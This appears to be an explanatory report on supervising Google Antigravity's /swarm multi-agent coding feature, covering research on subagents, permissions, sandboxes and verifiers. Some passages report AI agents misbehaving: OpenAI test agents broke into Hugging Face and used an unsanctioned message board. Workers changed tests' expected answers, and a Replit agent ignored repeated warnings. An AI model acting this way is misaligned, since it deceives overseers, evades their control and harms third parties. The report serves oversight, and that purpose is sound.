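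Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Current models are well above that on many benchmarks. But 45% is only a rough threshold, because their statistical model explains just 37% of the variation in performance and the newest models in the study date from 2025. *Do More Agents Help? (2026)*, which compared seven setups on ten benchmarks using the older GPT-4.1, likewise found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

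### Building a whole program

A study from November 2026 is a better match for the big jobs /swarm is meant for. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build complete programs and libraries, then scored the results on hidden tests. They mostly used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They compared an agent working alone with one that could start up to 20 subagents and decide how to use them.

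Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo gives the agent a written specification of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, without the source code, so that it can run the original and its own version on the same input and compare the output.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents |
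|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02, 27 minutes | 70.6%, $11.56, 19 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69, 39 minutes | 77.4%, $18.32, 40 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5%, $1.77, 18 minutes | 71.0%, $5.52, 24 minutes |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50, 61 minutes | 84.2%, $14.30, 52 minutes |

Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Gains this small could be partly luck. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so an average over 30 tasks would have a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. Of the 4.7-point gain in the last row, 2.5 points come from a single task, where the lone agent scored 13% and the team 88%. Still, the subagents scored higher in all four comparisons, so there is probably a small real gain.

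The times are more surprising, because subagents took longer in two of the four rows. They saved over a quarter of the time on NL2Repo and a seventh with GPT-6.1 Sol. In the date library example, the swarm needed 40 minutes instead of 135, but that assumed six independent packages. In these benchmarks, the agents had to design a program whose parts fit together. NL2Repo tests each module separately, and after five minutes the teams already passed 47% of the tests, compared with 17% for one agent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules, and the teams wrote that file later than the single agents did.

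A single agent does at least as well as a team on these tasks when both spend the same amount. With a $3 budget on ProgramBench, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent reached 67.6%, while the team had nothing that worked. This helps reconcile the results with those of Kim and colleagues, whose teams had no larger budget than the single agent.

Lyu and colleagues also tested cheaper teams, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the main agent and the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna as its subagents. These teams still cost more than Sol working alone, and they scored about 2 points lower on both benchmarks. A swarm whose workers run on a cheap model could have the same problem, but the gap between Sol and Luna was unusually wide. Luna's input price is a twentieth of Sol's, while Hydrogen's is three-eighths of Carbon's. A swarm also has verifiers, which could run on the stronger model.

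The study didn't test /swarm. Codex's subagents share one folder and report to the main agent, with no message board or separate verifier. Better coordination might increase the gain, but it would also add to the cost.

### Checking, fresh contexts and smaller files

Subagents helped more on hard tasks. Lyu and colleagues ran sixteen of ProgramBench's hardest tasks and found that subagents added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, rebuilding the database tool atlas, a single agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%.

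Much of the difference came from how thoroughly the agents checked their work. The single agents tended to stop as soon as their own tests passed, even when those tests were narrow. On another database tool, a single agent declared the job finished without ever connecting to a database. So Lyu and colleagues added an instruction to explore the original program thoroughly and record its behaviour before writing any code. With this instruction, a single agent reached 75% on atlas. Over the sixteen tasks, the instruction added 6.7 points and raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised the cost by 275%.

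The averages overstate how much the instruction helped on most tasks. Its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so it must have helped a lot on a few tasks and little on the rest. It also barely helped GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. It's still worth trying before paying for a team because it costs so little.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that subagents matter less as models improve, because the average gain on the sixteen hard tasks fell from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 and then 2.8 with the two newer models. But on the ten hard tasks in their random sample, which are among the same sixteen, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4 points. With so few tasks and such variable runs, it's too early to say whether better models will make teams unnecessary.

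Some of a team's benefit on very long jobs comes from starting with an empty context. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours. They then took a single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and had one agent resume the old conversation while another started a new conversation every three hours. The new conversations made faster progress at first in every comparison. On a program called delta, which displays the differences between files, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh agents looked at the whole program and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A user can get this benefit without a team by opening a new conversation when progress stalls.

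Teams also wrote tidier code. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team split its code across 22 files. The team finished 16 points ahead, but it spent $1,201 and the single agent spent $260. The team was also clearly ahead at equal cost. Delta was the only one of the three tasks where teams had a clear lead at equal cost with both models, and each setup ran only once.

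A smaller test of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 had similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, they lowered the average from 94.4% to 90.5%, mostly because of one task.

### How many agents, and how to divide the files

A team's results also depend on how it divides the work. *When Parallelism Pays Off (2026)* tested Claude Code's agent teams on a benchmark of complex projects with many dependencies. The teams were the fastest and cheapest of four methods, at 680 seconds and $0.38, but passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than agents working in sequence did. Giving each agent its own files cost 60% more without improving the code. Co-Coder, the paper's own tool, did better by keeping closely connected files with the same agent. It also let each agent start as soon as the files it needed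 were ready.

This supports splitting the online shop by package. It also suggests that the usual advice to give each file to only one agent isn't enough, because two agents can edit different files that depend heavily on each other.

There is less evidence about the right number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems (2026)* reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. But total token use, which is what a user pays for, kept rising as the team grew, so eight isn't necessarily the best size.

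Specialised roles may matter less than they seem to. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage (2026)* replaced the expert roles in a multi-agent system called DyLAN with generic assistants. Accuracy was 54.4% with assistants and 53.4% with experts, which suggests that the system's gains came from making more attempts rather than from expertise. This result doesn't count against swarms, whose workers differ in which piece of the code they have rather than in personality, but it is a reason not to spend much effort on their job descriptions.

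### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead agent that checked results. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, so if a single agent failed 40% of the time, a team would fail between 44% and 52% of the time. The comparison between the two designs still favours checking the work before combining it.

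Parallel coding has its own kind of error, in which pieces that are correct alone don't work together, as with the pace function and the chart. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents (2026)* gives the example of a renamed field, and notes that checking each agent's branch separately can't reveal the error. *Passes Alone, Fails Together (2026)* attributes such failures to agents working from outdated information about each other's changes.

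*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage with 155 pairs of coding requests. In some pairs, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capitalization while another wants an option for descending order, so both agents replace the same line. In the other pairs, the two pieces of code have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

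When a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent received both requests, it satisfied both in 62% of the conflicting pairs and 86% of the pairs that shared an interface. Two agents that each received one request and didn't know about the other succeeded in 16% and 57%. Letting the two agents exchange messages closed a small part of the gap and used more tokens. The agents usually wrote about the right things, but some read the messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

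A swarm should do better than this because its coordinator sees the whole request and can settle the interface in advance. The trouble with messages is more relevant to a swarm, since a worker's warning on the message board helps only if the other workers act on it.

In the same study, the single agent's success rate rose from 62% to 98% on the conflicting pairs and from 86% to 100% on the others when it could use the tests to debug its work.

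Even a main agent that knows the whole plan can fail to assign the work that connects the parts. Lyu and colleagues had a team of agents rebuild the interpreter for the Lua programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to part of the core, but no agent had the job of providing it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those depended on that access.

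The main agent can also break finished work. On a compiler called solar, it added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, which every import line in the language contains. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the problem. Single agents made such mistakes too, but the teams broke their code more often and more severely. Two of 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

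### What a test of /swarm would need

None of these studies tested /swarm. A useful comparison would give the swarm and a single agent the same tasks, the same model and the same number of tokens, and score both on tests that neither could see. It should also include a single agent told to check its work thoroughly. Otherwise, the swarm could win merely because its verifiers ran checks that the single agent hadn't been asked to run.

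If swarms vary from run to run as much as Codex does, the test would need about 80 tasks, with each setup run once per task, for a gain of two points to be twice the standard error. At the GPT-5.6 Sol costs on ProgramBench, where the team spent more than the single agent, those 80 pairs of runs would cost about $1,900, a small sum for Google.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The most striking result from another laboratory's team of agents is Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote out every step of a simplified version of his proof in Lean, so that a computer could check it.

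According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. They ran on an internal research model about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 and produced around six billion output tokens. At Carbon's December price of $20 per million, that output would cost about $120,000, excluding input.

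Anthropic says the human contribution to the mathematics was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. Google has been much less specific about the experts on its /teamwork projects.

The first attempts also used several agents but failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, the project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha.

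Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, and the agents use it to choose what to prove next. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. If theorem C relies on A and B, then once all three have precise statements, one agent can prove C assuming A and B are true while two others prove A and B. The map also helps an agent that has lost its earlier context, because it records the project's state outside any conversation. Plain-language descriptions let agents search for theorems they can reuse.

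The separation works like agreeing on function names and date formats before two workers start on the shop. But mathematics has a big advantage over ordinary software because Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish its statement exactly. A finished piece will therefore always fit, while a date function can match the agreed format and still return the wrong date.

As with Zircon, there was no single-agent run for comparison. But the failed attempts show that coordination mattered, because adding more agents hadn't been enough. A smaller project suggests the method doesn't need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude Max subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

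### What Antigravity's users reported in November

Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Neon是好车，奈何Antigravity跑不起来* (2026), published on 20 November, collected complaints from developers who use Antigravity every day. Its headline calls Neon a good car that Antigravity can't get moving. The main complaints were unstable operation, mistakes on long tasks and unpredictable quotas.

Several developers described slow responses, stuck tasks and unavailable models. One had updated the app and asked for a change to a few lines of code, which should have taken seconds. The agent searched and repeated itself for an hour or two until the developer force-stopped it.

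On 17 November, an Ultra subscriber published tests in which Gemini 4 models in Antigravity could lose the beginning of a conversation without warning once it passed about 128,000 tokens. Hydrogen and Neon have context windows of about a million tokens, roughly eight times that length. The user published steps for reproducing the problem, so the report deserves more weight than an ordinary complaint.

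Another Ultra subscriber reported that 16 subagents kept showing as running and using quota long after they had finished. Huxiu adds that users find it hard to predict how much quota a complex task will use. The article includes no reply from Google.

These complaints are about Antigravity in general, not /swarm, which may or may not have the same faults. If it does, the coordinator of a long job could reach 128,000 tokens and lose the start of the user's instructions, though workers with short conversations might never get that far. Finished subagents that keep using quota would waste more of it in a swarm, which relies on idle members using no tokens.

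Users also had praise, mostly for Neon. They liked its speed and how it reproduced web page animations, and some called it a cheaper substitute for Anthropic's Opus.

### A prototype and a code-review test

Huxiu also reports two comparisons of Antigravity with Claude Code and Codex. In September, a team at the company Kommunicate had all three build the same system for handling email. Antigravity's prototype had the most features, including automatic retries and a management dashboard, but some of its features went beyond the request. It also never connected to a real Gmail account and crashed twice on startup.

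In October, TLE Labs tested how well the three tools review code, using 168 proposed changes. It measured how often the tools flagged good code and what share of the real defects each found, giving more weight to serious defects.

| Tool | False alarms on good code | Defects found, weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | 5.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code | 20.7% | 89.2% |
| Codex | 47.8% | 91.6% |

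If 20 of 100 changes contained equally serious defects, Antigravity would find about 14 of the defects and wrongly flag 4 of the 80 good changes. Claude Code and Codex would each find 18, but Claude Code would wrongly flag 17 good changes and Codex would wrongly flag 38.

Which tool is best depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Developers who have to investigate each one may well prefer Antigravity, since people stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. In a swarm, a worker agent would investigate, which uses tokens but little human time, while a missed defect goes into the finished code. A swarm's verifier should therefore flag possible defects more readily than Antigravity did in this test.

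The test is weak evidence of how /swarm's verifiers perform, because it took place before Google released the command and Huxiu doesn't say which models the tools used. A verifier can also run the code, which catches some defects that reading doesn't. If /swarm's verifiers also flag too few problems, a user could ask for stricter checks in the prompt or have another company's tool review the combined changes before merging them.

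## What a person can see and stop while a swarm runs

The user who starts a swarm is the remaining check on any defects its verifiers miss. While the agents work, the user can see the message board, a list of the agents, and a graph of the work and the messages between agents. The user can also approve or refuse a worker's tool call, post to the board, stop a worker, and review the code changes.

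### The board, the list and the graph

In the online shop from the earlier examples, the coordinator did not tell the payments worker to keep storing times in UTC. A user who notices this can post the instruction on the board, addressed to that worker by name, and the other five can carry on. Without the board, the user would have to interrupt the coordinator and rely on it to pass the message on correctly.

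The list of agents is a good place to spot a worker still busy long after the others have finished. The graph is more useful for judging how well the coordinator divided the job. If the accounts worker and the reports worker exchange far more messages than the other workers, their packages probably depend on each other, and one worker might have handled both better.

Stopping a worker leaves its task unfinished, and other agents may be waiting for the result. It makes sense to tell the coordinator why, so it can reassign the task instead of starting an identical worker that makes the same mistake.

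Some users may have hidden part of this information without realising it. According to Copes, people who choose Science or Design on first launch get the Knowledge Work layout, which hides the terminal, code changes and Git. A scientist who starts a swarm to write a simulation should switch to the Software Engineering layout, which also shows a card for each subagent.

A user can also leave the computer and operate desktop and terminal sessions from any browser, using Google's Remote Control feature.

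### Permissions for nine agents

Antigravity's permission settings determine which actions an agent can take without asking. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* describes four modes for the terminal version:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| strict | Use tools that only read |
| request-review (the default) | Take actions that the user has approved in advance |
| proceed-in-sandbox | Run terminal commands inside a sandbox, which limits what they can reach |
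| always-proceed | Run any command and write any file |

In the desktop app, each project has its own settings. According to Google, these include a general security preset, the file paths and web addresses an agent may use, and the external tools available to it. The members of a swarm work on one project, so they presumably share its settings. If so, an overly permissive rule would apply to all nine agents in the shop job (one coordinator, six workers and two verifiers).

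Suppose the job produces 60 permission requests. A single agent takes 135 minutes, so the user gets a request about every two minutes. The swarm takes 40 minutes, so the requests arrive every 40 seconds, and the verifiers would add more. But a request stops only the agent that made it, at least until another agent needs that agent's work.

Approving actions in advance reduces the interruptions, but the rules can be hard to write. *Day 21：沒有人在螢幕前面的時候，權限要怎麼給* (Lafin, 2026) describes testing them on a school administrator's computer. A rule that allowed one web page also allowed other pages on the same site. Command rules were much stricter, because a new command had to exactly match one of the 116 already allowed in the settings, which were mostly complete lines left over from past tasks.

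Exact matching works badly for a swarm because six workers testing six packages may type six slightly different commands, each needing its own approval. The problem would be more serious if rules that forbid commands also require an exact match, because a rule against one delete command would miss a variation of it. Enola.dev's *Google Antigravity* (2026), an AI-generated reference page, says that rules forbidding a command take precedence over those that ask or allow, and gives `command(git)` as an example of a rule. Most people would expect that rule to cover every Git command, but Lafin's test suggests it may not, so it is safer to try a rule out before relying on it.

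Another solution is to refuse helper agents' requests automatically. A design document for OpenClaw's own swarm feature takes this approach to avoid flooding the user with prompts, and has the refused requests reported to the script that started the agents. This is safe, but a refused agent can't finish its part of the work unless it finds another way.

A refusal can also look like success. Lafin ran Antigravity in the background, where it couldn't ask for permission, and told it to read a public web page. It denied its own request to read the page and stopped after nine seconds, with the same exit status as a completed task. A coordinator that checked only that status would count the work as done.

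The opposite approach is to allow everything, which the terminal version offers through the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option. This takes more effort in the app. A reply in the forum thread *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* lists four groups of settings to change, because web pages and commands outside the sandbox have their own lists. The extra steps are annoying for someone who wants no interruptions, but they make it harder to remove every restriction by accident.

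### What the sandbox protects

A sandbox limits what a command can do, even if no person looks at the command. *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* gives the example of a project whose test script contains a hidden command to read the user's private login keys. When the agent runs the tests, the operating system blocks the command from reading files outside the project folder, and the command fails with an error.

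The sandbox is especially useful for a swarm because it applies the same limits to every command, however many agents are running. But it is off by default in the settings Google shows for the terminal version, so a user has to turn it on before starting the team.

How the sandbox works may depend on the computer. Google's terminal tutorial describes an isolated container with no access to the local network. An earlier documentation page, quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, describes a protection built into macOS, with Linux support still to come. DeepakNess tried the sandbox but soon turned it off because Antigravity kept requesting the same administrator command.

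A sandbox doesn't stop workers from damaging each other's files inside the project. Worktrees are meant to prevent that. A sandbox also doesn't protect a live database if the user has connected the agents to it. And it doesn't check whether code is correct, so a worker can convert every date incorrectly without leaving its folder.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A July 2026 incident shows why it matters that people can read what agents write to each other. While OpenAI was testing agents' cybersecurity skills, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

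Agents that share a board can build on what others have found, so anyone who judges the risk from one isolated agent may underestimate what the group can do. If the people running the test had known about the board and followed it, they would have been more likely to notice the break-in early.

/swarm differs from this in important ways. Google built its message board on purpose, the user can read it, and the agents are supposed to cooperate. /swarm is also part of an ordinary product for writing software, not a test of hacking skills. So the incident is not evidence that swarms are likely to attack anything.

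It does show that agents may find a way to communicate that their developers didn't intend. Members of a swarm have less reason to look for one, because they already have a board. But they can also write notes in the project's files or in commit descriptions, which a user who reads only the board could miss. Notes left in the code would show up in the final review.

### Why a readable board may not be enough

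Google's board makes a swarm easier to supervise than a team whose messages the user can't see. The benefit depends on whether anyone reads the board in time and on what the agents write there.

If each of the nine agents in the shop job posts twenty messages of 200 tokens, the board ends up with 180 posts and about 27,000 words. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take almost two hours, while the job itself takes 40 minutes. A busy user will have to read just the posts to @all and the verifiers' objections, and look at the rest only when something seems wrong.

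A person who checks every ten minutes would also see the most important decision, how the coordinator splits the job and briefs the workers, only after the workers have acted on it. The coordinator does this in the first five minutes. By the first check, six workers have each spent five minutes following their briefings, and any mistake in the briefings is already in the code.

The user can avoid this by asking the coordinator to post its division of the work and wait for approval before starting any agents. A second pause before the merge is also worthwhile. With worktrees, changes stay out of the user's own copy until the merge, so the coordinator can do a lot between checks without lasting harm to the code.

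Omissions in the posts are harder to deal with. A worker could accurately post "Email package finished, all tests pass" whether it had fixed the code or changed the tests' expected answers.

Artifacts partly share this limitation. A browser recording of the working page is decent proof, but a walkthrough is only the agent's description of its own work. The user doesn't need to know a worker's reasons if the original tests, which the worker couldn't change, pass on the combined code.

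### Approving without reading

A permission request holds an action until the user agrees, but it is a weaker control than it seems because people tend to stop reading warnings they see repeatedly. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt in which people clicked through 70.2% of one type of security warning in Chrome. It also cites a 2020 review that found attention declined after two or three exposures.

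A browser warning differs a little from an agent's request, because the warning interrupts someone who wants to see a website, while the request comes from an agent the user has put to work. Still, a person who gets a request every 40 seconds probably won't read the sixtieth as carefully as the first. Lafin knows the risk but admits to allowing everything in daily use, because each job needs different websites and commands, and the rules have to be set before the job starts.

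Digital Applied suggests asking for the user's approval only when an action can't be undone. This works well for a swarm because edits in a worktree are easy to discard and the sandbox can contain most test commands, so workers can do both without asking. The user would still need to approve actions such as publishing the code, changing a live database or emailing customers. If the shop job produces three of those requests instead of 60 of every kind, the user has time to read each one.

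An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt, so an instruction can't replace a permission rule. Digital Applied mentions a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit ignored eleven warnings in capital letters to leave a project alone. Lafin also distinguishes the two, and checks the files after telling an agent not to edit any, because the agent may not comply.

Allowing everything also makes an agent more useful to an attacker. Digital Applied reports that a malicious program spread through the software tool Nx in August 2025 exploited three command-line agents. With a swarm, the user's approval might cover nine agents at once.

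### How independent is the verifier?

A verifier is the best way to handle too many posts because it can read far more than a person can. But its approval is worth less if it shares the workers' weaknesses, and by default it may well run on the same model as they do.

A verifier is independent partly because it starts without the worker's reasoning, but it can lose that independence by reading the message board. Suppose a worker posts that an old refund test was out of date, so it corrected the expected answer. A verifier that reads this first may accept the explanation. Asking verifiers to look at the changes and run the original tests before they read the posts would help keep their judgement separate.

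A model that sometimes changes a test to make its own work pass could still be good at catching another agent that does so, since it gains nothing by approving bad work. Testing this would require giving verifiers finished code with known shortcuts and comparing how many they catch when the worker used the same model as the verifier and when it used a different one.

Until then, using a different model for the verifiers still seems safer if Antigravity allows it, though protected tests matter more. Two Gemini models may have learned similar habits, so one of the Claude models in the menu would probably be more independent.

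### Reviewing the combined changes

The final review is the user's best chance to catch what the verifiers missed, and it doesn't require following the board. The user can read the code changes, comment on them and send them back. For the date library, that means reading hundreds of small edits, most of them nearly identical, so it is easy to start skimming.

The user does better to start with the changes that don't fit the pattern. Any edit to an existing test needs an explanation, because the shop was supposed to behave exactly as before, and so does any change a worker made outside its own package. The user can then read the payments package closely and sample the others, since a wrong date on a refund does more harm than one in a search result.
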